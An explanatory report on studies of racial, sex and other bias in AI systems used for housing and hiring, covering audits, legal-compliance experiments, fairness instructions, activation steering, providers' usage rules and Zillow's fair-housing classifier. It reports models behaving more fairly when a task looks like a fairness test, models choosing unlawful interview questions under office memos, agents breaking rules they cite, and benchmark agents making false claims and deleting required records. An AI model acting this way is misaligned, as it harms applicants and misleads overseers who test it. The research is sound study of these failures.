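The number of models that steered usually went up with the extra information, even though a buyer's budget and commute are better grounds for a recommendation than race. White buyers kept getting mostly white areas, and black buyers mostly kept getting black areas, except in Houston. The results for Hispanic buyers were the least stable, and some models directed them away from Hispanic areas.

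Samad and colleagues attribute this to a model's freedom to interpret a request. A wish for "community" fits many postcodes, so the model has to infer what the word means for this buyer. Its training text about the city reflects decades of segregation and describes places partly by who lives there. If the model interprets "community" differently for a Hispanic buyer and a white buyer, they get different lists of postcodes for the same wish. Neither buyer asked for neighbours of their own race, and an estate agent who assumed they wanted them would be steering.

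The audit is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because it measured what the models recommended, not how they reached those recommendations. The buyers also stated their race, which real buyers may seldom do. All seven models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are old by now. The differences between cities are perhaps the most useful result for anyone who runs such a service, because a test that finds no discrimination in Chicago is weak evidence that there is none in Houston.

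### Rules learned from a few hires

The biases described so far came from training. Models can also form new ones while performing a task. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people.

The player fills vacancies in an imaginary city whose inhabitants belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy, such as doctor or janitor, and one applicant from each group. The player picks an applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, regardless of group, but the player does not know this.

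If the first doctor is a Tufa and does well, the player tends to choose another Tufa as the next doctor. That one will probably also succeed, and the player never discovers that a Weki would have done equally well. After 40 rounds, the city has Tufa doctors and Weki janitors, and the player has a theory about which jobs suit each group.

Wu and colleagues measured the result with a *stratification index*. If *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to each of the game's four job types, the index is 2 + Σ *p* log₂ *p*, averaged over groups and games. It equals 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if each group's hires are split equally between two types, and 2 if each group is hired for only one type. Random choices would give 0.25, because 40 rounds are too few for the hires to come out perfectly even. Human players scored 0.84. The strongest models from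 each developer averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

These biases did not come from the training data, since the groups were fictional and the pattern changed from one game to the next. Newer and larger models had higher bias scores than earlier ones, although they do better on a standard test of known stereotypes. The researchers suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results and therefore stop experimenting sooner.

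With a 90% success rate, the player loses nothing by repeating the same choice, and the models did experiment more when Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10%. But when they gave GPT-4o more realistic odds, which varied by job, its index was still 0.60 or 0.82, depending on whether it reasoned step by step before it answered. In another version the groups really did differ, and the researchers asked two models afterwards which group was best at each type of job. Although the models had formed firm habits, they were right only 26.3% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%.

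A real CV contains much more than a group label, which probably weakens the effect. In a similar task about where to resettle refugees, the index fell by an average of 0.70 when the researchers added each person's age and education, and by 0.42 when they added hair colour and tattoo shape. Adding age would be a problematic remedy in recruitment, because it would replace one protected characteristic with another. The game is closest to a hiring assistant that stores earlier decisions and is told how the hires turned out. If a manager innocently tells such an assistant that the last two people from a certain university didn't work out, the assistant may turn that remark into a rule.

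Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair, appealing to values such as equality, and describing the city as one that valued fairness. These instructions sometimes helped, but much less than changing the goal itself. When the researchers made diversity part of what the models had to maximise, every model except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have.

The researchers acknowledge that requiring the model to spread jobs evenly can lower the number of successful hires if candidates differ in education, for example. The requirement also makes the model take account of each applicant's group, and a real employer who did that with race or sex could be discriminating against anyone who lost a place as a result.

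### When the model has to infer the group

Many of these experiments told the model the person's race or sex directly, whereas CVs usually only hint at it. A model might recognise a fairness test from the explicit label and behave well for that reason. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested whether models still behave fairly without the label.

In one study, 14 models responded to 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible decisions, one of which was better for the person described. Each model first decided without being told who the person was. In the second version, it was given four people labelled by race and gender and told to suppose that one of them was the person in the dilemma. In the third version, a logic puzzle replaced the labels, with clues such as "A and C have the same race". The puzzle had only one solution, so a model that solved it had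 the same information as in the second version.

The researchers counted how often information about identity changed a model's decision to the person's disadvantage. That rate was 4.4 percentage points higher with the puzzle than with the labels, while changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Twelve of the 13 models in the main analysis identified both race and gender correctly in more than 93% of the hardest puzzles. The effect remained when the researchers counted only correctly identified cases, so confusion about identity alone does not explain it.

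Shafiei and colleagues call this *performative compliance*, meaning that a model behaves more fairly when the situation looks like a fairness test. Smaller open models changed most, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed modestly, and three models, including GPT-4o, instead became more favourable to the person when they had to solve the puzzle.

The 4.4 points measure harsher decisions, which is not quite the same as discrimination. On average, the models became less favourable to every racial group and every gender, including white people and men. The stronger evidence of discrimination is that the change was uneven, largest for Hispanic people and among the smallest for white people. Whether the same thing happens with CVs is uncertain, since the dilemmas were not about hiring and presented ethnicity as a logic puzzle, which job applicants do not do. But the result is a reason to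 distrust a fairness test that relies only on explicit labels.

### Whether a human reviewer corrects the result

Employers often respond to such findings that a person makes the final decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington tested how much protection human review gives, with 528 people recruited online in the United States.

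Each participant read a job description and five CVs and picked three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Asian, both black or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated race. The participants first chose without help and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually written the recommendations themselves to control how biased the advice was.

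Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they received neutral recommendations or none at all. When the recommendations were moderately biased, at levels the team had derived from tests of real models, participants favored whichever group the recommendations favored. When the recommendations included candidates of only one race, participants still followed them about 90% of the time.

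The participants were not necessarily professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. Still, they had only five CVs to read and had shown that they could choose evenly without help. The recruiter with 400 files has less chance to notice a pattern, especially if she reads only the 20 that her assistant ranked highest. In the experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which aims to detect subconscious bias.

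## Do models refuse unlawful requests, and does an instruction to obey the law help?

Suppose the recruiter now has a shortlist and asks her assistant to prepare the interviews. She pastes in her company's policy, which requires interviewers to assess every candidate's health, family commitments and availability on religious holidays. In the United States, employers cannot legally ask many of the questions this would involve. The assistant could refuse, leave those questions out, or follow the policy.

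Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, tested what 18 models do in this situation and whether a reminder of the law changes it.

### Choosing 25 questions from 200

The researchers assembled a bank of 200 interview questions, 150 lawful and 50 unlawful under US federal law. They drew the unlawful ones from guidance by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. These cover disability (15 questions), religion (11), sex or marital status (7), national origin (6) and genetic information (6), and the other five concern pregnancy, race and skin colour. None concerns age, so the results don't show how a model would respond to a recruiter who wants to avoid older applicants.

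Nine American lawyers checked the question bank. Three lawyers read each of the 50 unlawful questions. At least two agreed with the label for 48 of them, but all three agreed on only 32. Most disagreements were about whether asking the question is itself a violation or only evidence that the employer intends to discriminate, so "unlawful" is slightly too strong for some of the questions.

Each model played a hiring manager at a private company with 50 employees, large enough for the federal laws to apply. It had to choose exactly 25 questions and return only their numbers. The score is the share of the chosen questions that are unlawful. A model that chose at random would score 25%, or about six unlawful questions.

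There were seven levels of context. The first gave only the job title, the second added six typical tasks, and the third added working conditions such as heavy lifting or rotating shifts. The other four levels kept all these details and each added a different memo:

- a hiring manager wants to know about the candidate's home life and health;
- a senior executive wants much the same, despite the company's hiring guidelines;
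- a company policy makes such topics a mandatory part of the assessment;
- an insurer requires information about candidates' medical histories.

The memos read like ordinary office correspondence and contain no attempt to trick the model. Each model did 100 trials at each level, five for each of 20 jobs.

### The effect of the memos

When models were given only job details, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices, and several models chose none. Models therefore mostly avoid such questions even when nobody mentions the law. They chose slightly more questions about disability for physically demanding jobs.

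All four memos raised the share of unlawful questions, and the company policy and the insurer's demand raised it most. Under these two, the share exceeded 40% for the least compliant models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions when it saw only the job title and tasks, but 63.4% of its choices were unlawful under the policy memo. That is about 16 of the 25, far more than random choice would produce, so the model was picking out the questions that the policy called for rather than overlooking the problem with a few.

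The senior executive's memo had the smallest effect. In most versions, the executive mentions the guidelines he or she wants to go beyond, which may have reminded the models that there was a rule.

OpenAI's newer models chose far fewer unlawful questions than its older ones. Under the insurer's memo, the share of chosen questions that were unlawful was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for the smaller version of GPT-5.4, and 0.6% for GPT-5.4 itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero throughout. But newer or larger models were not always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Flash.

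An employer could not have identified the safe models by testing them on job details alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had a perfect score on such a test. Across models, the share of unlawful questions chosen from job details alone was only weakly related to how much the memos changed a model's behaviour, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

The models chose questions about disability and genetic information roughly three times as often as questions about race or colour. Within a topic, they tended to choose questions that sounded practical. Under the memos, the question about childcare arrangements appeared in 12.85% of trials and the one about the number of children in 4.89%. For religion, the question about which holidays a candidate observes appeared in 10.50% and the one about religious affiliation in 2.61%. A question about holidays works much like a proxy, because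 it seems to be about the rota but the answer can reveal the candidate's religion. However, some of the memos mentioned caring duties and religious observance, which may explain part of the preference.

### Refusals and extra reasoning

Models had little opportunity to refuse, because the task required them to return only a list of numbers. Nghiem and colleagues also scored a refusal as zero, the same as a list of 25 lawful questions. Neither answer breaks the law, but the score alone does not show which one a model gave.

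In a smaller trial, four models wrote their own 25 questions. Under the policy memo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 73% of the time and identified the legal problem. The other three never refused, and 6% to 11% of the questions they wrote were unlawful, compared with about 1% or less without the memo. Another 24% to 31% were legally problematic. Other AI models made these judgements, so the figures are rougher than those from the fixed bank, but the memo clearly had an effect here too. The trial also shows that a model may refuse a request in one format and answer it in another.

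Sonnet's score in the main experiment is hard to interpret for a related reason. Without a legal reminder, its unlawful share averaged 2.47% over the seven levels, but the average was 0.10% in the 675 of 700 trials where it returned exactly 25 questions. Nearly all its unlawful choices came from the other 25 trials, in which it did not follow the format. Sonnet may have listed questions to warn against them, and the software may have counted them as selections. If so, the score understates Sonnet's compliance.

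Letting three models reason before they answered did not lower their unlawful shares under the policy memo. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 63.4% to 80.0% with a small reasoning budget and to 71.4% with a large one. The share for Qwen3 235B, a Chinese open model, rose from 20.0% to about 35% with either budget. Sonnet's average also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The extra reasoning seems to have made Gemini and Qwen follow the policy more closely.

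Asking a model to explain its assessments of CVs does not reliably reduce bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports a test of 18 models in which asking for reasons tended to increase bias, though the effect varied by model.

### Reminding the model of the law

Nghiem and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three kinds of legal reminder. The short one told the model in one sentence to make sure its questions complied with federal employment law. The detailed one also named five statutes and told the model not to choose questions about protected characteristics. The longest added excerpts from the statutes and regulations, bringing it to about 1,700 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

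The reminders helped a good deal with the memos but made almost no difference with job details alone, since there was little to correct. The table gives the median reduction in the share of unlawful questions across the 18 models, in percentage points.

| Memo | Short reminder | Detailed reminder | With excerpts from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Senior executive | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
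| Company policy | 5.72 | 10.59 | 10.91 |
| Insurer | 5.61 | 7.53 | 6.86 |

Models that had followed the memos most closely could improve far more than the median model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful share, averaged over the four memos, fell from 36.9% to 1.2% with the detailed reminder. The excerpts from the law gave most models almost no further improvement, and one small model, Qwen3.5 9B, did slightly worse with them.

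The researchers suggest that the models may already know enough law to comply, but lack a reason to put it before the memo until they are instructed to obey it. The best evidence is the short reminder, which doesn't say which questions are unlawful, so a model that drops them after reading it must already have been able to recognise them. The short reminder achieved more than half of the detailed reminder's median reduction under the policy memo, and about three quarters under the insurer's memo.

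The detailed reminder tests that idea less cleanly because it lists the characteristics to avoid, and so comes close to describing the 50 unlawful questions. Some of its additional effect may come from making the task easier.

An experiment outside discrimination law also suggests that models often break rules that they have recognized. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt contained a state regulation on buying from environmentally certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. Over all conditions, the models complied 43.5% to 89.5% of the time. They broke the regulation more than 6,000 times, and in 96% of these cases they mentioned it in their stated reasoning.

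Mentioning penalties could reduce compliance. When the prompt worded the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models always complied. When the prompt added that a fine was small and unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance dropped from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Employers should probably test the effect of penalty details before adding them to a legal reminder.

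The reminder's position may also matter. In the hiring experiment, it came after the memo, immediately before the list of questions. A company that sells hiring software would more likely put it in the system prompt, and the recruiter would paste in the policy later. In the purchasing experiment, which is closer to that arrangement, pressure from managers and employees caused many violations even though the rule was in the system prompt. A software company may therefore get a smaller reduction in practice than Nghiem and colleagues measured.

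Instructions also affect whether AI agents comply with copyright law. According to *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), agents broke the law far less often when the user told them to comply. When the user told them to disregard legal constraints, open models chose copyrighted material much more often, while proprietary models changed less. This sensitivity to instructions is a serious weakness in any safeguard that depends on the user's wording, because a recruiter who wants to discriminate will not tell the model to obey the law.

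### How human HR staff compared

Nghiem and colleagues gave the same task to people in the United States with hiring experience, most of whom worked in human resources. Of the questions chosen by participants who passed both attention checks, 1.20% were unlawful when participants saw only the job title and tasks, and 11.63% were unlawful when they also saw the policy memo. Nine of the 18 models exceeded 11.63%, and six of those exceeded 20%.

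Among human participants given the policy memo, the detailed reminder reduced the unlawful share to 1.89%. The samples were small, with 34 to 41 people in each condition, and about half of the participants had failed at least one attention check. When inattentive participants were included, the reminder reduced the unlawful share only from 12.03% to 6.77%.

The people who failed the checks may not have read everything, which also happens in offices. A legal notice at the top of a long form can't help an interviewer who skips it. In this respect, a reminder may work better on a model than on a person, if the model gives it enough weight.

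### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

A model can leave out an unlawful interview question because the question is visible in the text. When a recruiter asks for a ranking, there may be no equivalent item to remove, since a candidate's name can slightly influence the result without appearing in any criterion. Employers can still tell the model not to discriminate, and early experiments suggested that this worked well.

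*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a rental contract. Each prompt described a person in a paragraph and asked for a yes or no, with yes always the better outcome for that person. The researchers varied only the person's age, race and gender.

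They measured discrimination by comparing log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's probability of answering yes. A group's *discrimination score* is the average difference between its log-odds and those for a white man aged 60. If the man's chance of a yes is 50%, a score of 1 means that the other group's chance is 73%.

Without any instruction against discrimination, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and was less favourable to people over 60. The researchers then added various statements to the prompt. One of the most effective was that considering protected characteristics was illegal, and another was an instruction to decide as if the model had not seen them. Each brought the average score down to about 0.15. A score of that size would change a 50% chance to about 54%.

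A model can avoid discrimination by giving everyone the same answer, but that would be useless to an employer. Tamkin and colleagues therefore checked how closely the model's decisions with the added instructions followed its original ones. The correlation was about 0.92 for these two instructions, so the model was still distinguishing between cases in much the same way.

They also warned that real users might supply longer documents, such as CVs, which could change the results. Two years later, another experiment showed that such details did matter.

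### When the prompt becomes more realistic

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple hiring tests like the earlier ones. They used four instructions against bias, from a basic reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With these instructions, the gap in interview rates between black and white candidates was close to zero.

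They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as an employer might. The instructions against bias stayed in the prompt. With details about Meta, the models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

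The gaps were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap caused by Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias was about as large after they removed that language.

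Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either characteristic. But in the purchasing experiment, the models usually cited the rule they were breaking. A manager who reads the models' explanations could therefore catch many purchases that break the rule, but would probably miss a biased shortlist.

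Removing names did not solve the problem. In one test, the CVs omitted names but listed membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates associated with Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically black institutions, over those associated with Georgetown or Emory. A university can also signal prestige or location, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

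### Changing what happens inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to prevent the model from using race and gender at all. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, at each of its layers. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. If the activations for black and white candidates differ consistently in one direction, changing them along that direction should make the model represent the candidates more similarly.

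To find the direction for race, the researchers ran the model on the short descriptions from Tamkin and colleagues' experiment. They averaged the activations for black and for white people, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction *u* of length 1. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the model later assessed a real CV, they replaced each activation *v* with

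*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction *u*. The formula moves every activation to the midpoint *b* along that direction and leaves its other components unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

In the realistic tests, this usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the bias in the test with the universities, even though the directions came from a different dataset with no universities in it. This is further evidence that the models had been responding to race in that test, and not only to prestige.

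Most of the models lost little general ability. On a standard test of knowledge, two of the four lost less than half a percentage point, one lost 1.1 points and one lost 3.7. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This method requires access to the model's activations, so the developer or a company that runs an open model itself could apply it, but a recruiter who uses a commercial chatbot can't. The researchers compared only black with white candidates and men with women, so the evidence doesn't cover age, disability or other protected characteristics. Their prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description.

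### Why the results differ

Newer models probably do not explain the difference between the results of Tamkin and colleagues and those of Karvonen and Marks. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias in the simple tests, but the same models showed bias when the prompts became more realistic.

One possible reason is that a short description with little besides a person's qualifications and identity looks like a fairness test. Shafiei and colleagues found that many models behave less fairly when they have to infer someone's identity, which fits this explanation. But their models became harsher, especially towards Hispanic people, whereas the models in the realistic hiring tests became more favourable to black candidates and women. Recognising a test may partly explain the results, but it does not explain the direction of the bias.

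The legal reminders in the interview experiment were easier to follow than an instruction to ignore race. The memo contained an explicit demand that conflicted with the reminder, and the model could check each question against the law. To ignore race when judging a CV, a model would have to recognise how race had affected its judgement and remove that effect. The model's explanations did not mention race, which suggests that it may not be able to do this, although explanations are an imperfect guide to how a model reached a decision.

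Other experiments with fairness instructions have had mixed results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which such instructions reduced bias against disabled candidates and another in which they only hid bias. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested a one-sentence request for a fair and unbiased answer on models that give economic guidance to people in India, including salary estimates. The request usually reduced bias, clearly so in GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, but not every model improved. In the hiring game described earlier, instructions to be fair helped less than changing the goal.

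Adding an instruction to obey the law takes almost no effort, so an employer has little reason to leave it out. To find out whether it works, the employer would have to run paired tests with the company description, job advert and selection rules that its recruiters use, and repeat the tests whenever any of these change. Separate filters could also check the request or the answer, but a biased ranking may contain no wording that they could detect.

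### Evidence on the newest models

Nghiem and colleagues collected the models' answers in March and April 2026, and developers have released several stronger models since. The progress from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 suggests that newer models may resist improper memos better, but the results for Google's models are a reason not to assume this.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models assessed job applicants, loan applicants and emergency department patients, whose names were the only signal of their race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing.

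When the researchers presented identical applications side by side under different names, the models described the task as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all the candidates equally, as expected for identical applications. In more informative tests, the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models spontaneously called only 2% of these a fairness test, and still showed no significant racial gap.

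This is encouraging, but the prompts were minimal, like the simple tests in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. They lacked the careers page and demanding selection rule that Karvonen and Marks used in other tests. Vohra and Ravikiran caution against treating their result as a certificate of fairness.

The developers' own reports are of limited help here. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to its previous models on prompts about bias, but this general comparison doesn't show how the model responds to an employer's policy memo.

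*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026 on ordinary business requests in a simulated company. Even the four best, which included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did something improper in 22% to 24% of their runs. Most of the violations were false claims, leaks of sensitive data or reliance on misleading text in the company's records.

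Models rarely breached a written policy directly. Five models did so, in a total of 13 runs. Almost all of those runs were on one task, in which a user who sounded senior repeatedly asked the model to delete records that company policy required it to keep. That task is the benchmark's closest match to the executive's memo in the hiring experiment. Only two of the 41 tasks involved HR records. One was about recording an authorisation for an employee and the other about confirming a dismissal, and neither required the model to choose between people.

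There seems to be no published test of whether these newest models would follow a company policy that calls for unlawful interview questions, or carry out a plain request to leave everyone over 50 off a shortlist.

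## What can filters, usage rules and interface design stop?

An employer can use safeguards other than the model's own refusal. The software may not offer the option a recruiter wants, and the model's developer has rules about how customers may use it. A guardrail classifier can check the recruiter's request before the model receives it, or check the answer afterwards, and someone can keep a log for later review. Most of these safeguards work much better against a request that names a group than against one that uses a proxy.

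### Options the interface does not offer

Removing an option is the most certain safeguard, because recruiters can no longer select it. Facebook removed options from its ad-targeting menu, and the UK audit criticised recruitment software for letting users filter searches by sex and ethnicity. But if the product also has a text box, recruiters can still type in the criteria that were removed from the menu.

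A company can still limit what users control through the text box. Ordinary code can select the homes or applicants that meet the stated requirements, so that the model only ranks those. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a narrow task of this kind. The models recommended New York homes to invented renters, choosing from a pool of 120 real listings for each renter. Lo varied signals of the renter's identity, such as the name or a mention of a housing voucher.

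Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference, and the exception slightly favoured the renter. Another 105 comparisons, on the characteristics of the recommended neighbourhoods, also showed no significant difference. Samad and colleagues had found steering when models could name any postcode. The fixed list may partly explain the different results, but the models and prompts also differed. Lo warns against applying the fixed-list result to open-ended searches.

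Code is also better than the models at applying exact limits. The models broke one of the renter's stated limits, such as the maximum rent, in 1.8% of their recommendations. Using code to remove the unsuitable listings first made this impossible.

In recruitment, the equivalent would be a form on which the recruiter chooses skills, licences and working hours, with no space for other requests. She could not ask for recent graduates unless the form included graduation year. But a recruiter who finds the form too restrictive can paste the CVs into a free chatbot, where her employer has no control over the interface.

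### The providers' usage rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for customers, but only Anthropic's mention discrimination by name. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids "discriminatory practices or behaviors" based on protected attributes, and lists race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. The list omits age, but it only gives examples, and another clause forbids users to break any applicable law, so a recruiter who excludes everyone over 50 would probably violate the policy.

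Anthropic also has special requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening or ranking job candidates, approving or ranking rental applications, and deciding on loans. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and the user must tell the person affected that AI was involved. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

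OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing, employment and credit. OpenAI also forbids customers to classify people by personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". A recruitment database that guessed candidates' ethnicity from their names, like the one in the UK audit, would seem to break this rule if it used OpenAI's models.

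Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains", such as employment, finance and housing. Like the other two companies, Google also forbids illegal activity in general, which would cover unlawful discrimination.

All three companies rely on a human reviewer for decisions about jobs, homes and loans. But in the University of Washington experiment, people largely followed biased recommendations. Human review also gives no protection when the reviewer is the person who wanted the exclusion. For example, a recruiter can ask for a shortlist without anyone over 50 and then approve it herself as the human reviewer.

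Anthropic's review and disclosure requirements also exempt cases where the model is "applying a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" and exercises no judgement about the individual. If the recruiter tells Claude to keep only people who graduated since 2024, Claude is applying a fixed rule. The exemption is reasonable, since a spreadsheet could do the same job, but many intentional proxies take this form. The ban on discrimination still applies to her request, but the duties to have a qualified person check the result and to tell applicants that AI was involved do not. These steps might have led someone to question the result.

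Steering also seems to fall outside these requirements. Anthropic's definition of high-risk housing uses covers applications, tenancies, evictions and foreclosures, but not advice on where to look for a home.

A usage rule gives the company grounds to act against a customer who breaks it, if the company notices. The rule does not block requests by itself, so somebody has to build a check into the system to stop a request before the model answers.

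### Zillow's Fair Housing Classifier

One such check, the Fair Housing Classifier, was designed specifically around American discrimination law. Zillow, a US property website, released this guardrail classifier in May 2024 with code that anyone can use (Zillow, 2024). Its main purpose is to prevent steering by housing chatbots.

A developer can apply Zillow's classifier to the user's question, the chatbot's answer or both. The classifier estimates how likely the text is to break the rules, and flags it if the estimate is above a set threshold. Zillow leaves the next step to the developer, who could refuse the request, ask the user to rephrase it, or replace the answer.

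The simplest filter is a block list, which flags any text containing a phrase on the list. In *FairHome*, Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues at Zillow (2024) tested a hand-compiled list of discriminatory and offensive phrases. It raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of the unlawful requests, since people can phrase the same request in many ways. A developer could run such a list first, because it is fast and takes little computing power, and then pass the remaining text to a trained classifier. The Zillow team tested the list and the classifier separately.

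To train the classifier, the team built FairHome, a dataset of about 75,000 examples. They started with actual property searches and questions that customers had asked through Zillow's ChatGPT plugin. Most of these appeared lawful, so legal experts wrote unlawful examples, and the team made more by inserting discriminatory phrases into lawful requests. They also collected a language model's answers and labelled the problematic ones sentence by sentence, because a long answer may contain only one unlawful sentence.

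The labelling rules depend on context, in what Bagalkotkar and colleagues call "a fine balancing act". Buyers may ask for Buddhist-style architecture and can generally ask for a home near a place of worship, but asking for a home in a Christian community is a violation because it expresses a preference for a religious community. A buyer may ask for a ground-floor bedroom because she uses a wheelchair. Housing restricted to people over 55 is acceptable, but "neighborhoods for young professionals" counts as a violation.

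Three annotators labelled the first 100 examples together to refine these rules, then divided the remaining work. For answers to lawful requests, a language model proposed the labels and a person checked them.

The researchers then used the examples to train BERT, an older and much smaller language model that is better suited to sorting text than writing it. They compared the trained model with the block list and several general-purpose models on 100 property requests. They asked the general-purpose models whether each request followed fair housing and lending law, once without examples and once with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

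They report three measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that really are violations. *Recall* is the share of violations that the filter flags. The *F1 score* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It equals 1 for a perfect filter and is low if either measure is low.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block list | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
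| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B, with examples | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large, with examples | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Zillow's classifier | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Zillow's classifier did best, although it is tiny compared with GPT-4. It had the advantage of training on thousands of examples labelled under Zillow's own rules. Some of GPT-4's errors may be disagreements with those rules, and the few examples in the prompt would have shown it what Zillow wanted. The general models are also old, so the table is weak evidence of how well a current model would work as a filter.

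The test was also small. The recall figures all fit a sample of 50 violations, of which the classifier would have caught 42 and missed eight. With so few cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Zero false alarms on 50 lawful requests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most real requests are lawful. Suppose a housing chatbot receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 are violations, and its classifier misses 16% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful questions. It would catch 84 violations but also stop 198 lawful questions, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. Bagalkotkar and colleagues say they would rather flag too much than miss violations, but the version they tested missed 16% of violations and raised no false alarms. A developer who shares their preference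 would probably lower the threshold for flagging and accept more false alarms.

### The same words in different circumstances

A well-trained filter can use the rest of a sentence as context, but it may also need facts that the sentence does not contain. Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI* describes the classifier as detecting language that violates federal, state or local law. One of Zillow's examples of a violation is a landlord's statement that a flat is not available to tenants with housing vouchers. Many states and cities forbid landlords to reject tenants because they use vouchers, but others don't. If the classifier has no information about the flat's location, it has to treat the statement the same way everywhere.

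This problem often arises with proxies in recruitment. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to prefer applicants from three postcodes near the depot. The job is repairing gas leaks, and the engineer on duty must arrive within half an hour at any time of night, so the preference is clearly connected to the work. Another manager at the same company sends an identical request for a payroll clerk who will work nine to five, partly from home. Here the postcodes have little to do with the job, and if few people from one ethnic group live in them, the preference may be unlawful indirect discrimination.

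The two managers' requests contain the same words, so a filter that receives only the request must block both or allow both. If it blocks both, the gas company can't use the system to find engineers who can respond in time. If it allows both, the payroll shortlist may exclude people for no good reason. Training the filter on more examples would not help it distinguish the two requests.

Even in the first case, the postcode may be a poor criterion. An engineer who lives just outside the three areas might arrive sooner than one inside them, and another might be willing to move. A better safeguard would be for the assistant to ask why the manager wants the postcodes, then suggest asking applicants whether they can reach the depot within 30 minutes when on call. This would not disadvantage the gas company. The payroll manager would have to invent a reason, and the assistant might believe him,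 but the log would then contain a false statement that someone could check.

### Can a guardrail apply a written policy?

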